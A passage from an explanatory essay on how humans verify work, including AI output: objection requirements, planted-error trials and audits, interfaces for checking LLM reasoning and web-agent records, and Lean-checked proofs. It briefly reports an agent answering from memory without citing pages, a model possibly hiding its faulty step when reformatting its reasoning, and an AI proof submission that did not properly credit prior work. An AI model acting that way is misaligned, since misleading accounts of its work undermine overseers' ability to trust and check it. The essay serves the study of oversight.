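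### Requiring a case against

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to judge studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find more fault with a study that contradicts their views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased didn't reduce this bias, but asking them whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite did. Emerson's reviewers could have asked themselves the same question before scoring the methods of a trial with a positive result.

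Before accepting a piece of work, an evaluator can routinely write down the most likely way it could be wrong and a check that would reveal it, then run the check. In the Django case, the objection might be that the flush command did nothing, and the check would be Gao's test of the command by itself. One or two objections are enough, since asking for too many can backfire.

Without the check, the objection may only make the evaluator more suspicious of all work, including good work. For example, arguments on both sides lowered people's ratings of correct common-sense answers. To see whether requiring objections is worth the time, suppose an evaluator reviews 100 successful pieces of work. Writing objections takes ten minutes per piece and raises the rejection rate from 40% to 60% for flawed work and from 10% to 18% for sound work. As in the earlier stopping-rule example, a missed flaw loses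 ten hours, and wrongly rejecting sound work loses three.

| | 25 of 100 flawed | 10 of 100 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved by catching more flaws | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Hours lost by rejecting more sound work | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| Hours spent on objections | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Net hours saved | 15.3 | −18.3 |

With these invented figures, the requirement saves time overall when a quarter of the work is flawed but wastes time when only a tenth is. An organisation could reserve it for work where a missed flaw would be expensive.

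Requiring an objection can also become a formality. An evaluator who must object to everything can always write that more testing would be useful, and a language model asked for an objection will nearly always produce one. Asking for a specific check makes empty objections harder, because someone can later see whether the check could have failed and whether anyone ran it.

### Planted errors and random audits

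None of these procedures shows whether evaluators are checking. One way to find out is to plant errors in some of the work, as researchers did with journal referees, and remove any the evaluators miss before anyone uses the work.

Small trials can easily mislead. Suppose evaluators catch eight of 20 planted errors (40%) when they see no explanation and four of 20 (20%) when they see one. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points in the opposite direction to 48 points in the same direction.

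The usual formula for the number of errors needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With catch rates of 0.4 and 0.2:

n = (1.270 + 0.532)² / 0.04 ≈ 81.2

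So the organisation needs 82 planted errors in each group, or 164 in all. Comparing one group with a fixed standard of 20% would take only 36.

The formula treats every planted error as independent, but a careful evaluator will catch more of them than a careless one. If each evaluator sees ten errors and the correlation between results from the same evaluator is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 156 in each group.

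Testing whether success and an explanation together reduce checking more than either alone requires even more data. Suppose evaluators catch 40% of errors in three of the four groups and 20% when a success comes with an explanation. Detecting that 20-point interaction would take about 173 independent errors per group, or nearly 700 in total. Good evidence on the combined effect is scarce partly because studies need samples this large.

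The errors also need to resemble real ones. Some have to leave the answer right, as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 does, or evaluators could catch them all by checking only the answer. Others should be omitted steps, which people in Park and colleagues' study found much harder to notice than contradictions. Evaluators who know errors are being planted may check more carefully than usual, so their catch rate may not apply to ordinary work.

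Random audits avoid the problem of artificial errors. After the evaluators have made their decisions, someone draws a random sample of all the work, including successes and failures, and a person who doesn't know the earlier verdicts checks it thoroughly. Auditing only failures can miss most of the unsound rationales. In the earlier Bayesian example, sound rationales succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%. If half of 1,000 pieces of work have unsound rationales, 250 pieces fail, 200 of them with unsound rationales. The other 300 unsound rationales are among the 750 successes, which an audit of failures wouldn't check.

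If an audit of 50 successes found six with unsound rationales, the estimated rate would be 12%, with a plausible range of about 6% to 24%. If it found none, the rate could still be as high as about 6%. If 1% of successes have a serious flaw, a sample of 50 will still include no flawed cases about 60% of the time. An organisation can sample expensive or dangerous work more often, as long as it corrects for this when calculating the overall rate.

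A plausible explanation can also mislead the auditor. It helps to plant a few errors in the audited work too, because otherwise, when an audit finds no errors, nobody can tell whether the sample had none or the auditor missed them.

### Interfaces that show one step at a time

Evaluators may also miss errors because long explanations are tiring to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different kind. Students judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, said which step was wrong.

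| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The diagram did best, though students didn't reach correct verdicts significantly more often with it than with the other two interactive formats. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took, so the students seem to have checked better without taking longer.

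The verdicts are weak evidence because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any format. With only one correct solution per student, or about 31 per format, the study can't reliably show whether the interfaces helped students tell correct solutions from wrong ones or only made them more suspicious. Locating the error is a better measure, because a suspicious student still has to find the step that contains it.

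The interactive formats also added colours, a summary of the problem and a fixed view of the question, so the study can't show which of these helped. The researchers kept the planted error in every format. In ordinary use, a model that turns its own reasoning into a diagram might remove the faulty step, and the reader would be checking a better argument than the one the model had used.

### Showing the evidence an agent used

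An AI agent's work on the web is harder to check because most of its record is irrelevant. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 such records in *HANSEL* and found that agents took about 12 steps per task on average, of which only about three mattered for verifying the answer. Their system, also called HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and shows them as working web pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted.

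Fourteen people each checked eight of an agent's answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any they thought were mistaken. They used HANSEL for four answers and an ordinary interface with source links for the other four. Both interfaces included the agent's full record.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on correctly completed tasks | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct final answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
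| Correct final answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL clearly saved time and raised confidence, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, the improvement was two more correct answers out of 28. People still submitted a wrong answer in nine of those 28 cases, though they may sometimes have noticed the mistake but failed to find the right answer.

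HANSEL also changed how people checked. With the ordinary interface, some began by opening a browser and redoing the task themselves. Participants who reached a correct answer with HANSEL never began that way, and they visited fewer pages overall. Since accuracy didn't fall, much of the browsing they skipped may have been unnecessary. But some participants mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted its answer without asking whether those actions were right. Zhang and colleagues suggest prompting people to inspect uncertain steps before they accept an answer.

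Showing the evidence can expose an omission that a written explanation would hide. In one record, an agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, and it answered from what it already knew instead of using a web page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, which should make a reader suspicious. But in tests, HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence, so someone who looks only at its selection will sometimes miss a page that matters.

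### Proofs checked by computer

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from a short list of basic assumptions, called axioms. Persuasive writing has no effect on this check. A reader still has to check that the author hasn't added convenient assumptions or left gaps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* therefore specifies that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for unproved steps.

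The proof checker can't verify that the formal theorem means what its author says it means. Suppose someone announces a proof that a sorting program works, but the formal theorem is only that the program's output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this theorem, so the announcement could be false even though the proof is valid. A stronger theorem would also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

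A milder version of this problem arose with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical theory in four dimensions. The physicist David Gross chaired a committee of five outside experts to review it. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the California institute where Gross works, describes the group's task as interpreting the result.

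In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. According to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026), the informal version ran to 1,147 pages, and the committee planned to release the Lean proof first.

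On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. But it also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction relies on.

| Question | How to answer it | Answer for the Yang–Mills proof |
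|---|---|---|
| Does every step follow? | A computer checks the formal proof | Yes |
| Is it the theorem that OpenAI announced? | Experts compare definitions and set further tests | Yes, after stronger tests |
| Does it credit the work it builds on? | Experts compare it with earlier research | Not properly |

The proof and its credits needed separate reviews. The proof is valid despite the missing credit, but its validity doesn't show where its ideas came from. A reader who knew only that the proof had passed the computer's check could easily have trusted the credits as well.

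Other experts couldn't examine the material while the committee reviewed it, and mathematicians objected to the delay. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay, so that a proof can appear with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they decided that the physics community should set any such policy, and they released the rest of the material at once, marked as unassessed, with a note of the problems they knew about.

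Even a correct proof of the right theorem can leave experts without an explanation they can use. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on a problem in quantum computing that OpenAI's AI later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is reportedly a Lean version, but calls OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque". He thinks he could perhaps check the calculations in an afternoon and still not know why anyone should have expected the approach to work.
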